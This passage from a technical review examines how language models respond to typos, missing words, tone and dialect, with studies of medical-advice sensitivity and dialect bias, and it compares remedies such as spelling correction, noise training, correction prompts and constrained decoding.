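mutual information = sum over all pairs (a, b) of P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

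Here a is the yes-or-no answer for the original message, and b is the answer for the altered one. A higher score is meant to indicate more stable decisions, but a model that gives almost everyone the same answer scores low even if its answers never change. For example, a model that recommends self-management to the same 2% of patients in both versions scores about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). A student who recommends it to 40% of patients and changes one decision in ten scores about 0.35.

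This is a serious problem here because the models hardly ever recommended self-management, while the students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often. The models' lower scores may reflect how rarely they gave this advice, so the scores don't show that the models were more sensitive to style.

The students changed their decisions more than the models did when GPT-4 rewrote a written case as a conversation or a summary of one. With summaries, they recommended self-management over 30 points more often. The rewriting may have dropped important details, or the students may have found AI-written text harder to interpret.

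### Experienced physicians

The same research group, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, published a better comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity*, in September 2026. They recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Three physicians judged each message, and the study used their majority verdict on the original message as the correct answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

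GPT-4o altered the gender or tone of the messages. The changes in tone were milder than in the 2025 study, often just an added "really" or "maybe". The first three columns below show accuracy on Reddit posts, averaged over the same three kinds of advice. The last column covers all the cases and alterations for which the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same.

| | Original posts (%) | Colourful (%) | Uncertain (%) | Change where the verdict was stable (points) |
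|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.1 | 85.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 79.8 | 81.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 80.8 | 78.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 71.4 | 72.5 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 61.2 | 61.4 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 64.2 | 67.9 | −1.3 |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original posts, but it lost about 10 points on versions with colourful language, twice as much as they did. The physicians' loss may be overstated because their votes helped set the correct answers for the original posts, which raises their score on those posts but not on the altered ones.

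The last column shows the models' losses in cases where the physicians' verdict didn't change. If the models had been responding to information that physicians also considered important, these losses should have largely disappeared. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and 9.4 points on advice about visits when the tone was uncertain. Qwen and DeepSeek lost far more on average. Much of the models' sensitivity to wording was therefore not shared by the physicians.

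The physicians' own figure in that column means little, because the researchers had selected cases in which the physicians' verdicts were stable. This selection removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the alteration. In the removed cases, some verdicts may have changed because the physicians learned something from the tone, and others because different physicians read each version. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent.

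### The direction of the errors was different

The main concern in the 2025 study was that altered messages led models to recommend too little care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altering the messages often made this worse. The two studies used mostly different models. The 2025 study also took the advice from free-form answers, while *Sense and Sensitivity* required a yes or no to each question.

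Both studies found that wording changed the advice, but they don't support a general rule about which way it changes. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) said they wanted to show that responses change, not that any particular change would reliably occur.

The later study also weakens the case for a general bias against women, since most of the gaps between female and male patients were small enough to be due to chance. One exception was MedGemma, whose advice about visits was 8.5 points less accurate for messages from women than for messages from men. When the researchers swapped the genders, accuracy was still 5.5 points lower for the messages originally from women. The gap should have reversed if the model had been reacting to the stated gender, so most of it probably came from differences between the cases.

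*Sense and Sensitivity* didn't test typos. It also didn't test any models released in 2026, so its results don't show how the strongest current models respond to a patient's writing style.

### Missing words and extra details

Removing information from a medical text generally harms a model's performance more than misspelling words does. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested three models on texts with typos, missing words, or words replaced by similar-sounding ones. The models had to identify emotions in tweets, sort medical abstracts by disease, or answer questions about medical notes.

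Performance fell by at least 5% in 44% of 270 comparisons, though the paper describes the models as robust. In the other 56%, it improved or fell by less than 5%. The typos were heavy, altering between a fifth and a half of the letters in each affected word.

In a smaller set of results that separates the three kinds of noise, performance fell noticeably in 16 of 24 comparisons with missing words, 9 of 24 with typos and 7 of 24 with similar-sounding words. It fell to less than half its original level in four comparisons, all with missing words. A person would struggle with many of those texts too, so the drop isn't necessarily a fault in the models.

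A higher score doesn't always mean better understanding. One model labelled an abstract about gallbladder cancer as describing a tumour, but the test's expected label was digestive disease. When typos obscured words like "cancer", the model missed that relevant fact and chose the expected label, which raised its score.

Adding information to a patient's story can make a model's diagnosis less accurate. Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, had a language model write 3,600 sets of patient stories, each with a plain version and two increasingly rambling ones. They trained three small models to diagnose patients from the plain versions, then tested the models on all three versions. BERT's accuracy fell from 98.3% on the plain stories to 79.2% on the most rambling ones, and Flan-T5's fell from 97.1% to 87.1%.

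Some of this loss may come from changes in the medical facts. In one example, the plain story mentions sensitive skin and dents in the nails, and the correct diagnosis is psoriasis. The most rambling version adds hives, pollen and a new cat, which could all suggest an allergy. A model that changed its diagnosis might be responding to the new evidence rather than misreading informal language. The test included no large modern model.

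These results on missing words and rambling stories don't show whether a model would send a patient home, because neither study tested that kind of advice.

### Judging people by their dialect

A doctor may have good reason to consider a patient's tone, but an employer has no good reason to judge an applicant by the grammar of a dialect. Language models understand African American English less reliably and can also associate it with negative traits.

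Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics called the matched-guise technique. In the original method, people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave models written text instead, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am". They then measured how strongly the models associated each writer with certain adjectives or jobs, without mentioning race. For pairs with the same meaning, the score for each word works like this:

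association = average of log [P(word | dialect text) ÷ P(word | standard text)]

A positive score means the model associates the word more with the dialect, and a negative score means it associates the word more with standard English. The researchers also used texts with different meanings, since people's topics can vary with their dialect, and the results were similar overall.

"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the most common stereotypes of African Americans in American surveys from 1933 and 1951.

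When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, but their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. Testing a model with direct questions about race would therefore miss the problem. Developers had trained both models on people's ratings of their answers, which seems to have changed the models' answers about race without removing the negative associations.

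A general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain the results well. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with errors, and neither accounted for the stereotypes. Individual features such as habitual "be", "finna" and "ain't" each triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

### Jobs and sentences

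The models were less likely to associate speakers of African American English with jobs in general, and the jobs they did associate with these speakers tended to be less prestigious. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest associations with the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. Singer and comedian also ranked high, which fits a common stereotype.

The average association score for 84 jobs was −0.046. With natural logarithms, this means a job was typically about 4.5% less likely after the dialect text than after the standard text. This small difference could still matter if a system ranks many similar applicants. The average also hides differences between jobs, which matter more to someone applying to be a professor than to someone applying to be a cook.

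In another experiment, the models had to sentence imaginary defendants who had committed first-degree murder. They chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. The models were also more likely to suggest convicting speakers of the dialect.

These experiments show that dialect alone can influence a model's decision, but not how often it would change a real one, because an employer would normally have a CV and a court would have evidence. That information could reduce the effect of dialect, though a model might also interpret it through the same stereotypes.

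### Later models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found similar associations in Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, which crowd workers had rewritten in standard English. The models rated how strongly each tweet showed 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers summarised the differences with a measure called Cohen's d:

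d = average difference between the two ratings ÷ standard deviation of the differences

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated tweets separately, most effects were small to medium. All three models rated tweets in standard English as more articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. For determination, d was below 0.2.

The differences generally grew when a model was given both versions side by side, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters because systems that rank job applicants may compare several people's writing at once. But the pattern was less consistent in other versions of Llama, so it may not apply to all models.

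As with the medical advice, differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so Kondapally and colleagues also averaged the size of the differences regardless of direction. Llama had the largest differences by this measure when it rated tweets separately, although most of its d values were small. Random variation also increases this measure, so a high value alone doesn't prove a bias against the dialect.

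The researchers also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This increased the bias of DeepSeek and the GPT model in side-by-side comparisons, but reduced the bias of DeepSeek and Llama when they rated tweets separately. Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contrary to earlier work. But Hofmann and colleagues had asked about African Americans without showing any dialect text, whereas these models saw both the dialect and its name, so both results can be true.

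Training may be one source of the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often favour standard English over African American English. A language model trained to score well with them could learn the same preference.

Kondapally and colleagues asked models to rate tweets, not to make decisions about jobs or criminal sentences, and none of the models they tested came out in 2026. They found that the negative associations persisted in models newer than the ones Hofmann and colleagues tested, but they didn't test whether the effects on jobs and sentencing also persisted.

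## Ways to make systems more tolerant, and what they cost

A developer might rewrite job applicants' messages in standard English before a model reads them, so that it doesn't judge applicants by their dialect. This would also fix typing errors, but it could change the meaning of some messages. Developers can instead train the model on noisy text, or change its prompt or the way it picks an answer. Each remedy helps the model handle some kinds of noise, but makes no difference for others or makes the model handle them worse.

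### Counting edits

A spelling corrector usually measures how far a typed string is from each word in its dictionary by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. The basic version, Levenshtein distance, counts insertions, deletions and replacements. "Teh" is two edits from "the", or one if swapping adjacent letters also counts as a single edit.

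The program builds up the answer from shorter pieces. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of the typed string and the first j letters of the dictionary word, then:

d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1 and d(i−1, j−1) + c

The first option deletes a typed letter and the second inserts one. The third compares the two current letters, and c is 0 if they match and 1 if one has to replace the other. For "fone" and "phone", this gives:

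| | (nothing) | p | h | o | n | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| f | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| n | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

"Fone" is two edits from "phone" but only one from "one" and "fine", so a program that chose the nearest word would never choose "phone". "2moro" is four edits from "tomorrow", too far for a corrector that considers only words within two edits.

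### The noisy channel

The classic solution, which Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trace back to work from 1991, is the noisy-channel model. It treats the typed string as a damaged copy of the intended word, and chooses the word w with the highest value of:

P(w) × P(observed | w)

P(w) is how common the word is, and P(observed | w) is how often someone who means w types the observed string. By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to the probability that the writer meant w. These invented figures are for "fone":

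| Candidate | Uses per million words | Times typed "fone" per million uses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| phone | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| fine | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| one | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| for | 9,000 | 0.1 | 900 |

The corrector chooses "phone" because people often spell it by sound, even though "one" and "for" are far more common words. A better corrector also estimates P(w), the probability of the word, from the context, since "the new" makes "phone" more likely than "for".

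The formula also shows why correctors over-correct. If "doomscrolling" isn't in the dictionary, its P(w) is zero, so the program can't select it as the intended word. To leave new words and unfamiliar names alone, a corrector has to reserve some probability for words that aren't in its dictionary.

### Normalising social media

Edit distance is of little use for abbreviations and phonetic spellings, so programs that normalise social media text need other ways to find possible corrections. The system in *Multimodular Text Normalization of Dutch User-Generated Content* splits the text into words, uses several modules to suggest corrections, and then chooses among the suggestions.

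Correcting text before parsing adds a stage to the pipeline, and mistakes there can cause errors in later stages. "Finna" is two edits from "final", so a simple corrector could turn "apple finna drop" into "apple final drop". The parser would then receive three correctly spelt English words, with no indication that the verb phrase was gone. Even a correct replacement can remove information, such as the emphasis in "sooo good".

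The benefit of normalisation may not justify the risk, since it barely helped the entity recogniser in the earlier tests on tweets. A safer design passes on both the original word and the suggested correction, so the later stage can use either.

### A word recogniser in front of a classifier

Correction helped much more in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, where a program searched for the most damaging typos. BERT had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the program tried every allowed one-letter change until BERT got the answer wrong. It did not alter short words or the first and last letters of words. People judged that 48 of 50 altered reviews still expressed the same opinion, so nearly all the added errors were due to the model rather than a change in the reviews' meaning.

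The defence was a small neural network that read the whole review and guessed the intended form of each word. Its input for each word was the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so swapping inner letters made no difference. It knew 10,000 words. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling the rest: leaving them unchanged, asking a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and replacing them with the neutral word "a". The table shows the percentage of reviews that each system classified correctly:

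| System | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| BERT trained on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| BERT trained on harmful typos | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spellchecker, then BERT | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, "a" for unknown words | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

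The most accurate recogniser didn't give the best protection. The system got 6.9% of words wrong with the second recogniser as a backup, compared with 10.6% with the word "a" as the backup. But an attacker who can misspell "beautiful" in dozens of ways gains little if most of the misspellings turn into the same harmless word. Pruthi and colleagues define a recogniser's sensitivity as the number of different outputs an attacker can produce, divided by the number of misspellings tried.

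On a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, replacing every unknown word with "a" lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, because it changed correctly spelt names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not lower accuracy on clean text. Against attacks that made two edits, accuracy was 81.5% with unknown words left unchanged, 82.5% with "a" and 31% with no defence. That test had only 200 examples, but leaving unknown words unchanged looks like the better choice for ordinary users, who aren't trying to fool the system.

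### Training on noise

Adding typos to the training text avoids a separate correction stage. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) did this in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, using a translation system that read each word as a sequence of characters. Each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance each of a character deletion, insertion, replacement or swap. The program made new random choices on every pass through the data, so the system rarely trained on the same typo twice.

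They tested the system on real misspellings inserted into clean sentences. These are BLEU scores for translation into English, without and with the noise in training:

| From | Clean text | Heavily misspelt text | Words misspelt | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 → 33.5 | 12.5 → 23.3 | 39% | 50% |
| French | 39.6 → 39.9 | 11.5 → 19.4 | 54% | 28% |
| Czech | 27.5 → 27.1 | 16.6 → 18.9 | 25% | 21% |

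The method lowered scores on clean text by less than one point. It also recovered about half of the German loss when only 10% of words were misspelt. When about 2% were misspelt, it gained 0.2 points, less than it lost on clean text, so it would be a poor choice for a service whose users make few mistakes.

On MTNT, a collection of real Reddit posts, noise training made almost no difference. The translation score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. The posts contain few typing errors and differ from edited text mainly in their new words, names, informal grammar and emoticons. French writers also shorten "catholique" to "catho", which takes five deletions, and training on single-letter typos doesn't prepare a system for that.

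### Why one kind of noise is poor practice for another

Karpukhin and colleagues also trained the German system on one kind of typo at a time and tested it on the heavily misspelt text. With no noise in training, it scored 12.5. Training on deletions raised the score to 17.4, insertions to 15.0 and swaps to 14.0, while replacements lowered it to 12.0. Training on all four kinds gave 23.3, but leaving out deletions gave only 15.0.

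They attribute this to the system recognising words by short runs of letters. A replacement leaves every other letter in its place, whereas a deletion or an insertion shifts the letters after it. The system learns to tolerate shifts only by training on them, and many real misspellings contain them. Belinkov and Bisk trained on swaps and replacements but not deletions or insertions, which may be why they found that synthetic noise gave little protection against real errors.

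A system can also learn particular misspellings without learning to handle misspellings in general. Pruthi and colleagues' BERT models did well on the typos in their training data but failed when an attacker misspelt other words.

Training a model on text with missing and swapped letters would probably do little to help it handle the wrong-character errors common in Chinese and Japanese. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* cites READIN, a Chinese benchmark built from typing errors of this kind and from speech-recognition errors.

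### Noise in the training of language models

Large language models' pretraining data already contains many misspellings, so adding noise during fine-tuning may help them less. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four open models on about 123,000 instructions, with none, some or all of them altered by misspelling, shuffling, deleting, replacing or inserting words.

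Training entirely on altered instructions, rather than clean ones, raised scores on MMLU questions with altered instructions by 0.1 to 0.5 points for three models and by 1.4 points for Llama 70B. Llama 70B also gained half a point on clean questions, so less than a point of its improvement came from extra tolerance. The maths results are hard to interpret because every model scored far lower with a quarter of the instructions altered than with all of them altered.

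These averages cover six kinds of alteration, including misspellings, and some of the others changed what the question asked. The trained Llama 70B answered correctly when the question read "Which sntnc has the correct adjectivee order". It answered wrongly when the program replaced "correct" with "following", but that question no longer asks for the correct order, so the expected answer doesn't follow from it, however much the model is trained.

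Noisy inputs do little harm in fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the effects of typos, grammatical errors and wrong answers in the training data of three small or old models. Qwen2's accuracy at judging reviews fell from 94.4% to 57.7% when 40% of the labels were wrong, but only to 94.2% with typos at the same setting. The experiment measured how well the models did their tasks after training, not whether they had become better at reading typos. The results give developers with limited time a good reason to check the answers in a training set before correcting its spelling.

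### Asking the model to correct the text first

Changing the prompt takes less compute than retraining, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding worked examples doesn't reduce the loss from typos. Telling the model to repair the text works better. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) compared several remedies on classification tasks and found that having the model clean up the instructions it was given worked best on average, while a method based on perplexity made the results worse.

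Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, split the job into two calls to a model. They showed GPT-4o pairs of clean and altered questions and had it write an instruction for correcting such text. A model used this instruction to rewrite each new question. GPT-4o also wrote a second instruction, for solving the corrected questions, and GPT-3.5 then gave the answers. These are its accuracy scores on three sets of maths problems with scrambled or changed letters:

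| Method | AQUA | GSM8K | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions, no remedy | 74.0 | 75.7 | 95.7 |
| Altered questions, no remedy | 57.9 | 69.1 | 89.2 |
| Correct and answer in one prompt | 53.2 | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| Correct first, then answer | 61.0 | 73.8 | 94.7 |
| Correct first, then answer with the second instruction | 63.0 | 73.9 | 95.3 |

Most of the gain came from the separate correction step. Doing both jobs in one prompt was worse than doing nothing on two of the three sets and no better on the third. It is unclear from the description whether the stronger GPT-4o also made the corrections, which would explain part of the benefit.

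A dictionary checker was less reliable. It replaced each unknown word with the most common word within two edits, regardless of context. This raised accuracy from 87.0% to 92.1% on one set of maths problems but lowered it from 89.2% to 86.4% on SingleEq. Mu and colleagues attribute the drop to corrections that turned important words into irrelevant ones.

The two-step method used 2.4 times as many tokens per question as asking directly. Nearly half of those tokens went on writing the two instructions, which is done only once, and they were spread over only 254 questions. A busy service would spread them over many more, so the method would use closer to a quarter more tokens than asking directly, although the user would still have to wait for two calls.

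Noise lowers the scores of later models less, so there is less to repair. On AQUA, the same kind of noise lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.4 points (one question), o3-mini's by 0.8 and o1-mini's by 2.8. The two-step method raised the scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini by about two points each and lowered o3-mini's by 0.4.

Reasoning models often correct the text without a special prompt. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), 67.3% of Qwen3's responses to problems with inserted junk characters included a rewritten problem, though sometimes with mistakes. An explicit instruction or an example raised the share to as much as 99.5%. A separate correction step may therefore be redundant for models like this.

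### Restricting the possible answers

Another remedy leaves the question alone and limits what the model can reply. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, did this for multiple-choice tests. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Their method subtracts a penalty from every token that isn't on a list of allowed answers, such as A, B, C and D. It then adds up each token's results over all the steps and chooses the highest total:

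score of a token = sum over steps of (probability − penalty if not allowed) ÷ temperature

The temperature is a constant that rescales the scores. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.40 and "B" 0.25, a penalty of 0.5 on "The" lowers its score to −0.10, so "B" has the higher score.

On MMLU, noise reduced the score of Gemma3 1B to 0%, and the method, together with a prompt that listed the possible answers, brought it back to 39%. Guessing would get 25% right, so misreading the questions can't fully explain a score of zero. The noise was mainly stray spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:", and the test accepted only exact matches. The model was probably replying in a form that the test rejected, and restricting it to the listed answers fixed this.

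This is useful for a program that has to read the model's output, but it is weak evidence that the method helps with misspelt words. The method also works only when the developer can list every acceptable answer in advance. If a typo makes a question meaningless, the restricted model still has to pick a letter and can't report the problem.

### Which remedy for which noise

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Some entries are judgements, because few studies have compared remedies on the same text.

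| Noise | What suits it | What can do harm | When to ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in ordinary words | A recent model with no extra step; for a weaker one, correction that uses context | A dictionary checker that ignores context | Rarely |
| Typos in numbers, names or codes | A check against existing records | Any automatic correction | Before acting on them |
| Variants such as "sooo" and "2moro" | Training on real posts | Normalisation, if emphasis matters | Rarely |
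| Dialect | Training on text by its speakers; activation steering for replies | Rewriting in standard English | When two readings lead to different actions |
| New words and slang | A web search or a definition | A corrector that picks the nearest known word | When a search finds nothing |
| Specialist abbreviations | The workplace's own list, plus context | A general dictionary | When two expansions fit |
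| Missing words | Nothing that works from the text alone | A fluent guess | Whenever the missing word matters |

Byte-level models also belong in the first row because they avoid the odd splits that typos cause, but they can't supply the meaning of a new word.

None of these experiments let the system ask what the writer meant. A question takes the user's time, so it is worth asking only if:

chance that the best guess is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong guess > cost of asking

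Suppose a system is 95% sure of its reading, and count the nuisance of asking the user a question as 1. If the harm from a wrong web search is 2, the expected harm of guessing is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so the system should just search. If the harm from a wrong entry in a medical record is 1,000, the expected harm is 50, so the system should ask whether "SBP" means blood pressure or an infection.

A system that asks the user to confirm only when it detects a possible error will miss mistakes that look normal. If a user types £840 instead of £480 for a payment, no corrector would flag the amount and no model would ask about it. The system can still show the amount and the recipient before it sends the money, which gives the user, the only person who knows the intended amount, a chance to notice the mistake.
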